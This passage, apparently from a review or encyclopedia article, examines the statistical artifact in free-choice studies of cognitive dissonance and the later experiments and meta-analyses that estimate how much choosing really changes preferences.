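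Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), used this example to criticise a well-known study of children and monkeys, *The Origins of Cognitive Dissonance* by Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007). In that study, 30 four-year-olds rated stickers by matching each to one of six faces, ranging from a straight mouth to a large smile. The researchers found sets of three stickers that a child had matched to the same face. Half of the children chose one of two stickers to take home, then chose between the one they had passed over and the third. The experimenter gave the other children one of the first two stickers at random, and they then chose between the remaining one and the third.

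Children who had chosen a sticker in the first round later took the one they had rejected 37 per cent of the time, while children who had been handed a sticker took the one they had not been given 53 per cent of the time. Egan and colleagues compared both figures with 50 per cent and concluded that rejecting a sticker had made children like it less. But 50 per cent is the right benchmark only for the children who made no first choice. Those who did choose would be expected to take the rejected sticker closer to 33 per cent of the time if their preferences had not changed, which is close to the observed 37. Holden (2008), in *Testing for Cognitive Dissonance*, also objected that children may give stickers the same rating without liking them equally.

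The exact benchmark depends on how reliably children choose what they like. If a child takes the better-liked sticker 94 per cent of the time, the expected figure is 37 per cent, which is what Egan and colleagues found. If the child does so only 80 per cent of the time, the expected figure is 44 per cent, which would allow for some real change in preference. With 15 children in each group, the study could not have distinguished these possibilities.

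Egan and colleagues ran a similar test on six capuchin monkeys, using M&M's of different colours. The monkeys took the colour they had rejected 40 per cent of the time. When they had been given a colour without choosing, they took the one they had not been given about 62 per cent of the time. The benchmark of one third does not apply exactly, because the third option was always the colour each monkey had been slowest to fetch. That might also explain the unexpected preference in the no-choice condition, though the researchers suggested that the monkeys thought the experimenter was keeping the better sweet for herself. As with the children, rejecting a colour is evidence that the monkey already liked it slightly less.

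Chen and Risen compare this mistake to the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens a different door with nothing behind it. A contestant who then switches to the other closed door wins two times out of three, though most people think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize. The host had to avoid the prize, so his decision is evidence for the other door he could have opened, but not about the contestant's door, which he was never going to open. In the fruit example, the girl's choice is evidence against the banana, which has lost a comparison, but not against the cherry, which has not yet been in one.

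### Chen and Risen's proof

The same reasoning applies to adults who rate or rank a long list of items, though it is harder to see. In a typical experiment, people rank fifteen items and then choose between the ones they ranked seventh and ninth. On average, about a quarter choose the lower-ranked item. Some researchers calculate each person's spread from that person's choice and test whether the average is above zero. Others follow Brehm in dropping those who chose the lower-ranked item and comparing the rest with a control group that never chose. Both methods treat people differently according to what they chose.

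Chen and Risen prove a theorem about people whose preferences never change. It requires three assumptions:

1. Ratings depend on preferences. In the simpler version of the proof, a person's rating of an item equals their true liking for it on average, with errors in both directions.
2. Choices depend on preferences, so that people are more likely than not to choose the item they like more.
3. Ratings are imperfect, so a person who rates one item above another probably likes it more, but not certainly.

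Now take everyone who first rated item A one point above item B. The proof has four steps.

1. Since preferences are stable and ratings are right on average, the gap between A and B should still average one point at the second rating.
2. Some of these people choose A and some choose B. Those who choose A probably like A more, relative to B, than those who choose B do. Their second gap should therefore be larger.
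3. The two groups together average one point, so the second gap must be above one point among those who choose A and below one point among those who choose B.
4. For those who choose A, the spread is the growth in the gap, which is positive. For those who choose B, the spread is the shrinkage in the gap, which is also positive.

For example, suppose that 75 per cent choose A and their second gap averages 1.2. The others, who choose B, must then average 0.4, because 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1. The spread is 0.2 for the first group and 0.6 for the second, which averages 0.3 overall. A psychologist would see preferences moving towards the choices people made, although nobody's preferences had changed.

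This explains why the 48 students Brehm dropped also seemed to shift toward their choices. Dropping them doesn't solve the problem. The remaining students chose the article they had first rated higher, so their true preference for it is likely to be stronger than average. A control group that never chooses still includes people who would have reversed their ranking, so it should show less spread. Brehm's gift group has the same weakness because nobody knows which article those students would have chosen, though it can show whether owning an article makes people like it more.

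The artifact also predicts Brehm's other main result, that spread is larger after hard choices than after easy ones. Researchers had taken this as a distinctive prediction of dissonance theory. Nearly everyone who ranks one item fourth and another twelfth will choose the fourth-ranked item, so the choice adds almost no information about their preferences. A choice between items ranked seventh and ninth is much more informative, so people should show more spread after it even if their preferences are steady.

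Chen and Risen also tested their assumptions on people ranking art prints. They found spread even in a rate-rate-choose control group, whose members ranked the prints twice before making a choice.

### A simulation with steady preferences

Izuma and Murayama tested the argument with a computer simulation in which they knew each participant's true preferences and held them constant. Each simulated participant had a true liking for each of 80 items. The program added a random error to each true liking and rounded the result to a rating from 1 to 10. The errors' standard deviation was half that of the true likings. The simulated participants then made choices, usually but not always favouring the item they truly liked more, and rated everything again with new errors. The researchers ran this ten-participant experiment 10,000 times.

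When the program paired two items with the same first rating, the chosen item received a higher second rating than the rejected one. When it paired an attractive item with an unattractive one rated more than two points lower, their ratings did not move noticeably further apart. Participants whose preferences could not change therefore showed the same contrast between hard and easy choices.

The simulation also reproduced a finer pattern. In choices between two attractive items, most of the spread came from a fall in the rejected item's rating, while in choices between two unattractive items, most of it came from a rise in the chosen item's rating. Regression to the mean is enough to produce this pattern. Two highly rated items probably both had errors that raised their first ratings, so both tend to fall the second time. The artifact also pushes the chosen item up and the rejected item down,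 so the chosen item ends up roughly where it started while the rejected item falls a long way. Dissonance theorists would expect the same pattern, since giving up something attractive and accepting something unattractive are the uncomfortable parts of a choice.

The size of the artifact depends on how much random error there is in people's ratings and choices. If ratings contain no error, two items with the same rating are equally liked, and the choice between them gives no information about preferences. If ratings are almost all error, the second rating barely reflects preferences. In the simulations, the artifact was largest between these extremes. Making choices more random always reduced it, because a random choice gives no information about what the person likes.

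This complicates comparisons of spread between groups. Several studies have found that Japanese participants show less spread than North Americans, and researchers have explained this by differences in how the two cultures view the self. Chen and Risen suggest that the artifact could also be smaller in one group, for instance if its members rank items more consistently or choose on grounds other than personal taste. They do not claim to know that this happened.

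### The error in the proof

In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) point out a mistake in the first step of the proof. Chen and Risen assume that if two items are a certain distance apart at the first rating, they will on average be the same distance apart at the second. But the first ratings contain errors, so when researchers select pairs with a large gap, they tend to pick pairs whose gap was exaggerated by those errors, and the second gap will usually be smaller.

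Alós-Ferrer and Shi show this with a simple model of two items, which we can call a mug and a lamp. A person's true liking is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 for the mug, and 2, 3 or 4 for the lamp. Each rating matches the true liking or misses it by one point, and we can set the chances of rating one point too high and one point too low at 0.2 each. We can also suppose that people choose the item they like less 10 per cent of the time, and choose at random if they like both equally. The model satisfies all of Chen and Risen's assumptions.

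Take the people who first rate the lamp two points above the mug. Their ratings of the mug and lamp must be 0 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, or 3 and 5, and these have probabilities of 1/12, 5/12, 5/12 and 1/12. Consider someone who rates the mug 1 and the lamp 3. The true liking for the mug is 1 with probability 0.75 and 2 with probability 0.25, because a rating of 1 comes from a true liking of 1 three times as often as from a true liking of 2. The true liking for the lamp is 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The true gap is therefore 0 with probability 0.05, 1 with probability 0.30, 2 with probability 0.50 and 3 with probability 0.15. Doing the same for the other pairs of ratings, and weighting by how common each pair is, gives the second column of this table:

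| True gap (lamp minus mug) | Probability | Chance of choosing the lamp | Spread if they choose the lamp | Spread if they choose the mug | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.042 | 0.5 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.9 | −1 | +1 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.458 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.9 | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |

The spread columns show averages. Ratings are right on average, so the second gap equals the true gap on average. A person with a true gap of 1 goes from a gap of 2 to an average gap of 1. The lamp's lead shrinks by 1, so the spread is −1 if they choose the lamp and +1 if they choose the mug. Since they choose the lamp nine times out of ten, the average spread is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8.

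The overall spread is then 0.375 × (−0.8) + 0.125 × 0.8 = −0.20. A first gap of 2 overstates the true gap three times as often as it understates it, so the spread is negative even though, according to the theorem, it must be positive. Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove that the spread is negative in this case for any error rates allowed by their model, and that it remains negative if the mug and the lamp are initially equally popular.

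The same calculation gives a spread of about +0.22 when the lamp's first rating is one point higher than the mug's and about +0.47 when the two ratings are equal. So the artifact is positive for close pairs and negative for distant ones. The gap at which it turns negative depends on the scale. In a larger simulation by Alós-Ferrer and Shi, with 80 items and ratings from 1 to 19, the spread was already negative at a gap of 2.

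They also show that the theorem holds for items with equal first ratings. If people's errors are independent and equal ratings do not guarantee equal liking, some people who rate two items equally truly like one of them more. These people are more likely to choose that item, and on average they will rate it higher the second time. Since the first gap is zero, the whole second gap counts as spread. In the model, the true difference between the mug and lamp averages about 0.58 points among people who first rate them the same. People choose the item they like more 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, so the average spread is 0.58 × (0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.47.

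Chen and Risen treat regression to the mean as negligible for the close pairs that most experiments use. In an appendix, they account for it by comparing the spread among people who choose with that of a control group that rates twice without choosing, rather than with zero. In the mug and lamp example, when the first gap is 2, the gap should shrink by about 0.33 in the control group and by 0.20 among people who choose. An experimenter comparing the two groups would still see a difference of 0.13 in the direction dissonance theory predicts. When the first gap is 1, the control group's gap should not change on average, so the difference is 0.22.

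The appendix theorem isn't true in general either. In Alós-Ferrer and Shi's counterexample, people first rate the mug and the lamp the same. Because people in this model usually like the lamp more, its rating should end up about 0.33 higher than the mug's on average, even without any choice. If people pick their less-liked item more than about 21 per cent of the time, the spread among choosers falls below that figure. This failure is narrower because it requires one item to be more popular from the start and people to choose rather carelessly. A control group that never chooses therefore often fails to remove the artifact, and sometimes overcorrects for it.

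### Designs in which the artifact cancels out

In the usual design, the researcher uses the first rating to decide which pair to offer and then uses the choice to decide which way to count the change. Together, these two steps produce the artifact. Selinger and Tapp show that the expected spread is zero if the researcher does not use the first ranking to select the pair.

Suppose the researcher decides in advance that everyone will choose between a toaster and a hairdryer. Each person ranks fifteen objects, makes the choice and ranks them again. If preferences do not change, the two rankings are independent draws from the same set of probabilities, so swapping them cannot affect the average spread. But swapping them also reverses the sign of the spread, because every rise becomes an equal fall. The average spread must therefore be zero.

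As in the usual experiment, people who choose the hairdryer probably do like it more. But they will tend to have ranked it higher both before and after choosing, so their liking for it does not show up as a change. The usual experiment goes wrong because the researcher picks two items that were close in the first ranking, so any true difference between them can appear only in the second.

The proof also works if the researcher draws two positions in the ranking at random for each person. One person might choose between the objects they ranked third and eleventh, and another between the seventh and eighth. This amounts to drawing two objects at random, so the expected spread is again zero. The researcher can instead assign each possible pair of positions to one person, which takes 105 people for fifteen objects.

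The spread averages zero over all possible pairs of positions, so positive spread for some pairs must balance negative spread for others. Selinger and Tapp calculated the expected spread for every pair in a simulated ranking of twelve objects. It was +0.70 for the objects in sixth and seventh place, +0.38 for those in seventh and ninth, and −1.03 for those in first and twelfth. The spread for first and twelfth is negative because an object ranked first can only move down and one ranked last can only move up.

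In designs with random positions, many people will face choices that are too easy to cause dissonance. Selinger and Tapp suggest asking a few people to rank the objects beforehand, choosing two that usually land close together near the middle, and offering that pair to everyone in the main experiment.

Even then, a positive spread would not have to come from dissonance. Choosing between a toaster and a hairdryer may make people think harder about how much they want each one, so that their second ranking contains less error than their first. Selinger and Tapp simulated people who became more careful in this way but whose true rankings never changed. When the simulation used every pair of positions once, the expected spread was 0.14 places instead of zero. The expected difference was only 0.01 places in Chen and Risen's comparison with a rate-rate-choose control. People may also remember what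 they chose and arrange the second ranking to match. Selinger and Tapp note that one could call this a change in attitude caused by choosing, but it could be explained without any discomfort.

### How much of the old evidence survives

The critique shows that a positive spread in a conventional free-choice experiment is not by itself evidence that choosing changed anyone's preferences. The pooled effect of 0.61 therefore mixes any real change with the artifact, and the pooled figure alone can't be used to separate them. The critique does not show that preferences stay the same after a choice. Its proofs and simulations assume stable preferences to work out what an experimenter would see if nothing changed.

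Alós-Ferrer and Shi think that the older studies are still informative together. They argue that if the studies had measured only noise, researchers would often have reported negative spread, but they have consistently reported positive spread. This argument is weaker than it looks, because dissonance researchers usually offer people close pairs, as Alós-Ferrer and Shi acknowledge, and the artifact is positive for close pairs. Studies that found negative spread may also have gone unpublished. And Brehm did record a spread of −0.37 in one of his easy conditions, before he corrected for regression to the mean.

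The consistency of Brehm's students is a better reason to think that the artifact does not explain everything, because the artifact is smaller when ratings are less noisy. For articles that students had neither chosen between nor read about, the correlation between first and second ratings was 0.95. If ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points, errors followed a bell curve, and about a fifth of students chose the lower-rated article, as in Brehm's data, dropping those students would create a spread of only about 0.1 points after a hard choice. Brehm found 0.92. This rough estimate may be too low, because students who remembered their first ratings could have repeated them, which would make the ratings look more reliable than they were. Brehm tried to limit this by handing out the second set of scales one at a time.

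The critique also affects some comparisons between groups more than others. If researchers assign people to groups at random and the groups differ only in something unrelated to noise in the rankings, the artifact should be about the same in each group, and a difference in spread may be real. In one experiment that Selinger and Tapp describe, students who valued science and wore a lab coat showed less spread than students who valued business or wore no coat. The researchers proposed that the coat reassured the science students about something they cared about, so they had less need to justify a choice. The artifact could explain this result only if the coat changed how consistently science students ranked things. Selinger and Tapp find it a stretch to explain all such results without dissonance, and conclude that the free-choice experiments taken together provide at least some evidence for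 it.

Other conclusions assumed that spread was a sign of preference change. In 2001 Matthew Lieberman and colleagues found that people with amnesia showed spread even though they had trouble remembering their choices, and some psychologists inferred that people can reduce dissonance without remembering what they chose. But the artifact does not require memory of the choice. Izuma and Murayama point out that it also appears in people who have not yet chosen.

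The artifact should be absent when somebody else makes the decision. Izuma and Murayama give the example of a 1999 study by Sonja Lyubomirsky and Lee Ross, who asked high school students to evaluate colleges before and after hearing whether they had been admitted. Students, especially happier ones, thought less of colleges that had turned them down. Because the college made the decision, a rejection is not evidence of how much the student had liked it all along, as the student's own choice to decline it could be.

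## Experiments that separate changed preferences from revealed ones

A person's own choice nearly always carries information about their tastes, unlike a college's rejection letter, so preferences that the choice merely revealed can look like preferences it changed. Since 2010, researchers have dealt with this problem in two main ways. Some measure the size of this artifact in a comparison group and subtract it. Others lead people to believe they chose something that chance or the experimenter picked. Most of these researchers still find that choosing changes preferences, but by less than the older studies suggested.

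### Choosing before or after the second ranking

Chen and Risen measured the artifact with a rate-rate-choose control, in which people choose only after they have ranked everything twice. In their first study, 80 students at the University of Chicago ranked fifteen postcard-sized art prints, made six choices between pairs of prints, ranked the fifteen again and made six more choices. Every student chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, half before the second ranking and half after it, by random assignment. All the other choices involved prints from outside the set of fifteen.

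Students in the second group had not yet made a choice to justify and did not know which prints they would choose between, so any spread they showed had to come from the information in their later choice. The table gives the results of this study and a second one, with d calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations.

| | Students per group | Spread when choice came before second ranking | Spread when choice came after | d of the difference | p |
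|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study One | 40 | 2.20 | 1.75 | 0.15 | above 0.50 |
| Study Two | 50 | 1.94 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.06 |

In Study One, about four fifths of the spread appeared without any choice to cause it. A conventional researcher would have seen only the spread of 2.20, which differs from zero (p < 0.001), and reported a change in preferences. Brehm's method would also have gone wrong. When Chen and Risen dropped the students who chose the ninth-ranked print and compared the remaining 28 with the whole control group, the seventh-ranked print's lead had grown by 1.36 places among the choosers and hardly changed among the controls. The difference was significant (p = 0.046), although the two groups had behaved almost identically.

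Control students who later chose the ninth-ranked print had already moved it up and the seventh-ranked print down. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the first ranking had caused dissonance by itself and led them to defend the order they had given.

In Study One the students made twelve choices but received only one poster, so each choice had about an 8 per cent chance of deciding which one they got. Chen and Risen thought this might be too little to cause dissonance. In Study Two, they gave 100 students a single pair to choose from and told them they would certainly get the poster they picked. The gap between the groups was larger, but it narrowly missed statistical significance.

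However, the students who chose first showed slightly less spread in Study Two than in Study One. The gap between them and the control group widened because the control group's spread fell from 1.75 to 0.94. If a guaranteed prize had made the choice more uncomfortable, the choosers' spread should have risen. Pooling the two studies gives a d of about 0.28, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to almost 0.6. The studies were too small to show more than that. If the true effect is 0.26, an experiment with 50 people in each group would reach significance only about one time in four.

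The control may also overcorrect slightly. Students who choose first may remember their choice and arrange the second ranking to match it, which the experimenter counts as an effect of choosing. Control students may likewise remember their second ranking and choose to match it, but the experimenter counts this as artifact. Chen and Risen checked for such a difference. The choice disagreed with the second ranking for 13 per cent of the students who chose first and 10 per cent of the controls. The similar rates are reassuring, but 40 people per group were too few to reveal a modest difference.

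Izuma and colleagues (2010), in *Neural correlates of cognitive dissonance and choice-induced preference change*, used the same control while scanning people's brains. Preferences changed more when the choice came between the two ratings than when it came after them. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that responds to rewards, followed the same pattern. This makes it less likely that people were only adjusting their answers to look consistent. But Izuma and Murayama report that the difference in ratings is significant at the 0.05 level only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction alone.

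### Bidding for snacks

In all of these studies, people said how much they liked things, and nothing depended on the answer. Voigt, Murawski and Bode (2017), in *Endogenous Formation of Preferences*, had people bid money instead. Participants, who had eaten nothing for four hours, received four Australian dollars and stated the most they would pay for each of 160 snacks. Half of the snacks could be on sale afterwards, and a message before each picture told participants whether that snack was one of them. The researchers used the random-price procedure described earlier, in which bidders do best by bidding honestly.

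Participants then chose between snacks they had valued almost equally, bid on all the snacks again, and made more choices. The researchers had saved half of the pairs for these later choices, so each person served as their own control. A separate group did the same task with liking ratings instead of bids. After exclusions, 35 bidders and 39 raters remained.

Bids rose for chosen snacks and fell for rejected ones, but only when the snacks were available. Hypothetical bids and liking ratings showed no such effect. Voigt and colleagues found these hypothetical answers unreliable and suggest that the noise may have hidden any real change. They repeated the comparison with two new groups, one bidding only on available snacks and the other only on unavailable ones.

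Economists often suspect that effects like this disappear when people have something to lose, so this result deserves weight. But the auction's design weakens it. The researchers told participants that the snack on sale would come from those they had chosen, so a second bid on a rejected snack could no longer win or cost them anything. In the control pairs, both snacks could still be sold at that point. Some participants may therefore have bid less for rejected snacks because the bid no longer mattered, even though they liked them as much as before.

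Experiments with this kind of control also disagree about which item changes. Voigt and colleagues list two that found no change, one by Chen and Risen and one by Coppin and colleagues. Three others, including Izuma's, found only that ratings of rejected items fell, and two found only that ratings of chosen items rose. Festinger's theory allows all of these outcomes, since either change relieves dissonance. With a few dozen people per study, a small change in both items could also easily be statistically significant for one and not the other.

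One of the studies that found a fall in liking for rejected items, *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* (Salti, El Karoui and colleagues, 2014), linked preference change to people's memory of having made the choice. This fits poorly with the earlier conclusion, drawn from uncorrected experiments on people with amnesia, that the change does not require remembering the choice.

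### Three years later

The effect of choosing on preferences matters much less if it lasts only a few minutes. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) had students in London imagine a holiday in each of 80 places and rate how happy it would make them, from 1 to 6. One group then chose between pairs of destinations, mostly ones they had rated equally. For the other group, a computer made the choices at random. Everyone rated the places again a few minutes later, and some rated them again after two and a half to three years.

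When Sharot and colleagues contacted the students years later, they still rated the places they had picked in a hard choice higher than they had at the start. Ratings of places that the computer had chosen did not change. To measure the artifact, the researchers asked the computer group to make their own choices at the end of the study, then sorted their old ratings by those choices. Sorted this way, the ratings from the first session showed a rise, but a smaller one than among the students who had chosen for themselves.

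Izuma and Murayama raise two doubts about this control. First, the control group chose about three years after the first session, while the other group chose during it. Because tastes drift, a choice made years later may be a poorer guide to what someone liked at the outset. The control group's artifact would then be too small, and the real effect would look too large. Second, Sharot and colleagues report a significant difference between the groups for the immediate ratings but not for the ratings made years later.

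The second doubt is more serious because the artifact should last too. If someone has always slightly preferred Greece to Thailand, her choice of Greece reveals a preference that will still be there in three years. Steady preferences should therefore produce a long-lasting spread, just as a lasting change would. Only a comparison with the control group at the later date could distinguish them, and by then nine people were left in each group.

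### Choices people only believe they made

When a researcher decides what people choose, their choices don't reveal their existing preferences, so there is no artifact to subtract. The difficulty is making people think the choice was theirs.

Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, told 21 people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash on the screen, too briefly to see, and asked them to press a button for the one they preferred. In fact the screen showed strings of symbols for two thousandths of a second. After each press, the computer displayed two destinations, usually ones the person had rated the same, with a star above the one on the side they had picked.

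In a blind choice, people believe they chose an item that was in fact assigned to them. After people made blind choices between destinations, their ratings of the "chosen" ones rose by roughly a tenth of a point on a six-point scale (p below 0.03), and their ratings of the "rejected" ones stayed the same. In two further groups, of 19 and 20 people, the computer openly made the choices, and neither group's ratings changed. The blind-choice task had included strings of symbols, which often stand for swear words and might have made it more emotional, so the researchers added the same strings to the second group's task.

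The evidence is weaker than this pattern suggests. The rise for the chosen destinations was not clearly larger than the change for the rejected ones (p < 0.1), which is the comparison that corresponds to spread. The choices were also hypothetical.

It is also unclear what changed. Participants thought that their button presses revealed unconscious preferences, so, as Nakamura and Kawabata (2013) point out in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, they believed they had picked the option they truly liked. Someone falsely told that she unconsciously favours Greece can sensibly raise her rating of it without feeling any discomfort. Sharot and colleagues accept that self-perception explains their results as well as dissonance does.

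In 2010, Egan and colleagues used blind choices to correct their earlier study of children and monkeys. They had four-year-olds choose between objects they could not identify, and gave monkeys the impression of choosing an object that the experimenter had already assigned. According to Izuma and Murayama, these procedures removed the artifact, but the researchers then measured preferences badly. They tested the children with a second blind choice, which cannot show what a child likes. They tested the monkeys with ten ordinary choices in a row, and if choosing changes preferences, the early choices could have changed the preferences that the later ones measured.

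Even younger children seem to show the effect. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* describes seven free-choice experiments with 189 infants who could not yet talk. The researchers concluded that choosing changed the infants' preferences much as it changes adults'. An infant who passes over a rejected toy for a new one may be attracted to novelty, or may have disliked the rejected toy from the start. The second possibility is the artifact that undermined Egan's 2007 study. The researchers report that neither accounts for the infants' choices. If they are right, choices can affect what people like before they have a developed idea of themselves, which is a problem for explanations based on protecting one's self-image.

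### Choice blindness

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) showed 40 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After each choice, the experimenter slid a photograph across the table. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to swap in the face the participant had turned down. The participant then explained why they had preferred the face they were given and rated both faces from 1 to 10.

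Choice blindness is the failure to notice such a switch. Participants spotted 11 per cent of the switches at once and another 9 per cent while rating the faces. At the end, they claimed to have noticed something odd about a further 13 per cent. That left two thirds of the switches undetected.

The researchers then showed all the pairs again, without tricks, and finally asked for a rating of each face on its own.

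| | Pairs without a switch | Pairs with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the original face again | 93.3% | 56.6% |
| Original choice's lead, first rating | +1.49 | −0.35 |
| Original choice's lead, final rating | +1.2 | +0.2 |

Since the switches were spread at random over the trials, people's true preferences should have been equally strong in the two columns. The artifact would also bias the experiment against this result, because a person's first choice is evidence that they liked that face more, and with steady preferences they should have chosen it again. The main analysis includes the switches that people noticed, which avoids the bias from dropping people according to how they behaved.

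The figures for undetected switches alone are less trustworthy. People chose their original face again in only 44 per cent of those pairs, compared with 83 per cent of the pairs in which they noticed the switch. But a person with a strong preference is more likely both to notice a switch and to choose the same face again, so being fooled may not explain all of this difference. Johansson and colleagues also treat 240 trials by 40 people as independent, which makes their p values too small, though the main differences are large enough to remain significant after correcting for this.

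Choice blindness therefore provides the clearest evidence that believing one has chosen something can alter later choices. The cause is harder to identify, because participants also had to defend the face they believed they had chosen aloud. Like the students who wrote essays in favour of higher fees, they thought of good points, which may have persuaded them. They might also have remembered which face they had supposedly chosen and repeated the choice to be consistent, although this is less likely for the final ratings, which they gave one face at a time.

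The change may also fade. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a computerised version of the experiment in Singapore, in which people again often missed the switch. Two weeks later, their ratings showed no difference between faces from switched and unswitched pairs.

### Items that never met

In 2012 Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried to avoid the artifact by comparing two items that people had never chosen between. Suppose someone rates a mug and a plate 5 each. The researchers ask her to choose between the mug and something she rated higher, and between the plate and something she rated lower. She will probably reject the mug and choose the plate. If choosing changes preferences, she should now rate the plate higher than the mug.

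At first the researchers kept only the cases in which people chose as expected. Izuma and Murayama show that this reintroduces the artifact. A woman who rated the mug 5 and then rejects it probably likes it a little less than that, and if she takes the plate, she probably likes it a little more than she rated it. The problem is worst when the items in each pair have similar ratings, and the spread that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found was indeed larger for such pairs.

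They also ran the analysis with everyone included, treating the mug as rejected and the plate as chosen whatever the person did. This calculation doesn't use people's choices, so steady preferences should produce no spread, but the spread was still significant. The method understates the effect because some of the "rejected" mugs had been chosen.

The experiment does not quite isolate the effect of choosing. The mug appeared next to something better and the plate next to something worse, and a mug may look shabbier beside a finer one even to someone who isn't choosing. To rule this out, the researchers would need a group that saw the same pairs without choosing.

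### Running the ratings backwards

Researchers can also look for preference change in data from experiments without a control group. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, describe an analysis of several earlier studies that does this by reversing time.

If preferences and noise both stay the same, ratings made before a choice should be interchangeable with ratings made after it. The earlier ratings should predict the choice as well as the later ones do, and swapping the two sets should leave the relationship between spread and choice unchanged. Suppose instead that chosen items lead rejected ones by 0.8 points before the choice and by 1.2 points after it. The spread is then 0.4 in the original order and −0.4 when the sets are swapped, so something must have changed between the two ratings. The analysis that Lee and Pezzulo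 describe found such an asymmetry, with more information about the choice in the later ratings.

The test is fair only if the experimenter did not use the first ratings to select the pairs. When people choose between items they have just rated equally, the first ratings cannot predict the choice, so the later ratings will predict it better even if preferences have not changed.

Practice is another possible cause of the asymmetry. Someone who has rated 80 holiday destinations knows the scale better the second time and may rate more consistently. Suppose the true difference in liking between two items has a standard deviation of 1 point across pairs, and the error in the first measured difference has the same standard deviation. The measured difference will then correlate with the true one at 0.71. If practice halves the error, the correlation rises to 0.89, so the second ratings will predict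 choices better even though the person's preferences have not changed.

Practice should have much less effect on the average gap between chosen and rejected items. Errors that are as often too high as too low cancel out in the average, so reducing them doesn't change it. Rankings and scales with a top and a bottom are an exception, because errors there tend to push items towards the middle and more careful answers spread them out. Selinger and Tapp's simulation of more careful rankers suggests that this effect is small. So a gap that widens on average is better evidence of a real change than ratings that merely predict choices better.

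The artifact that Chen and Risen describe appears even when ratings are equally noisy both times, so it does not depend on ratings improving as people get used to the scale. Sharot and her co-authors describe the criticism as if it did. Practice would add to the artifact, but it is not a serious problem for the controlled experiments. In a rate-rate-choose design, both groups rate everything twice, so they get the same practice with the scale. In a blind choice, practice cannot favour the "chosen" item, because the choice has nothing to do with what the person likes. Weighing up two items may still make people surer about those two in particular, but Selinger and Tapp calculate that this would barely affect the difference that Chen and Risen measured.

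### Pooled estimates

In 2013, Izuma and Murayama pooled the four comparisons that they thought handled the artifact properly: two from Chen and Risen, one from the brain-scanning study and one from the blind choice of holidays. They estimated the effect at d = 0.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42), less than half of the 0.61 from the older meta-analysis. One of the four figures is partly a guess, because the blind-choice paper did not report a correlation that they needed and they used the one from the brain-scanning study instead.

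Eight years later, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled a much larger set of 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all of which used some correction for the artifact. They estimated d at 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49) using several methods, including a Bayesian analysis, and found no evidence that publication bias explained the result. This is compatible with the earlier estimate, whose interval extends to 0.42.

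This is the best evidence that choosing usually changes preferences a little. Unless the corrections share some flaw, it rules out the artifact as the explanation for the whole effect. Publication bias remains a concern. Tests for it commonly check whether small studies show larger effects than big ones, as they would if small studies were published only when they had dramatic results. Such a test has little to compare when nearly all the studies are small, and these 43 averaged about 51 participants each.

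The large replication of the essay experiment found no effect of perceived choice, although meta-analyses of small studies had found a substantial one, which is a reason for caution here. The free-choice literature has the advantage that researchers corrected its main flaw before pooling the results, but a meta-analysis of small studies is still not equivalent to one large study. Detecting a d of 0.26 80% of the time would take about 230 people in each group, far more than in any of the rate-rate-choose experiments described above.

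### A large experiment with lotteries

In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) tested whether choosing can by itself change preferences. Such an effect would matter to economists, who infer what people want from what they choose. Their test was much larger and used real money and no deception. They registered their plan, and the journal reviewed it, before they collected any data. The paper appeared online in August 2021 and in a journal issue in 2023.

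In one experiment, researchers controlled what people chose by making one option obviously better. Lottery A, for example, paid £4.70 with a probability of 32 per cent and £1.50 otherwise. Half of the participants chose between A and a copy in which the chance of winning £4.70 was only 27 per cent. Anyone who prefers more money to less will take A. The other half chose between A and a copy in which the chance was 37 per cent, and they should reject A. (In other versions, the researchers changed the prizes instead of the probabilities.) Random assignment thus determined who chose A and who rejected it, although everyone decided freely.

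After eight choices of this kind, participants made eight more, each between a lottery they had already seen, such as A, and a new one, such as B, which pays £3.70 with a probability of 38 per cent and £1.70 otherwise. Neither A nor B is plainly better. If choosing A had made people like it more, those who had chosen it earlier should now have picked it over B more often than those who had rejected it. At the end, the researchers drew one of the sixteen choices at random and played the chosen lottery for money.

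The researchers recruited 720 people in the United Kingdom online and another 120 for a baseline group, who made their first eight choices between unrelated lotteries. They lost two people's data and, as planned, excluded anyone who had picked an obviously worse lottery at least once. That left 586 people in the main comparison.

| Earlier experience of the eight lotteries | People | Times picked later, out of 8 |
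|---|---|---|
| Had chosen them | 298 | 6.05 |
| Had rejected them | 288 | 6.02 |
| Had not seen them | 95 | 6.06 |

The difference between choosing and rejecting was not significant (p = 0.37), and the result was much the same when the researchers put back the people they had excluded. They had calculated that they needed 650 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, and they ended up with slightly fewer. But they would have detected an effect of 0.26 about nine times in ten, and one of 0.40 almost every time.

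People who had seen the lotteries before were also no more likely than the baseline group to pick them. Familiarity alone often makes people like things more, which in other experiments could be mistaken for an effect of choosing.

### Why the lotteries may differ

Real money probably isn't the explanation, although it is an obvious difference from the holiday and art-print studies. Voigt and colleagues found their effect only when people bid real money for snacks they could take away.

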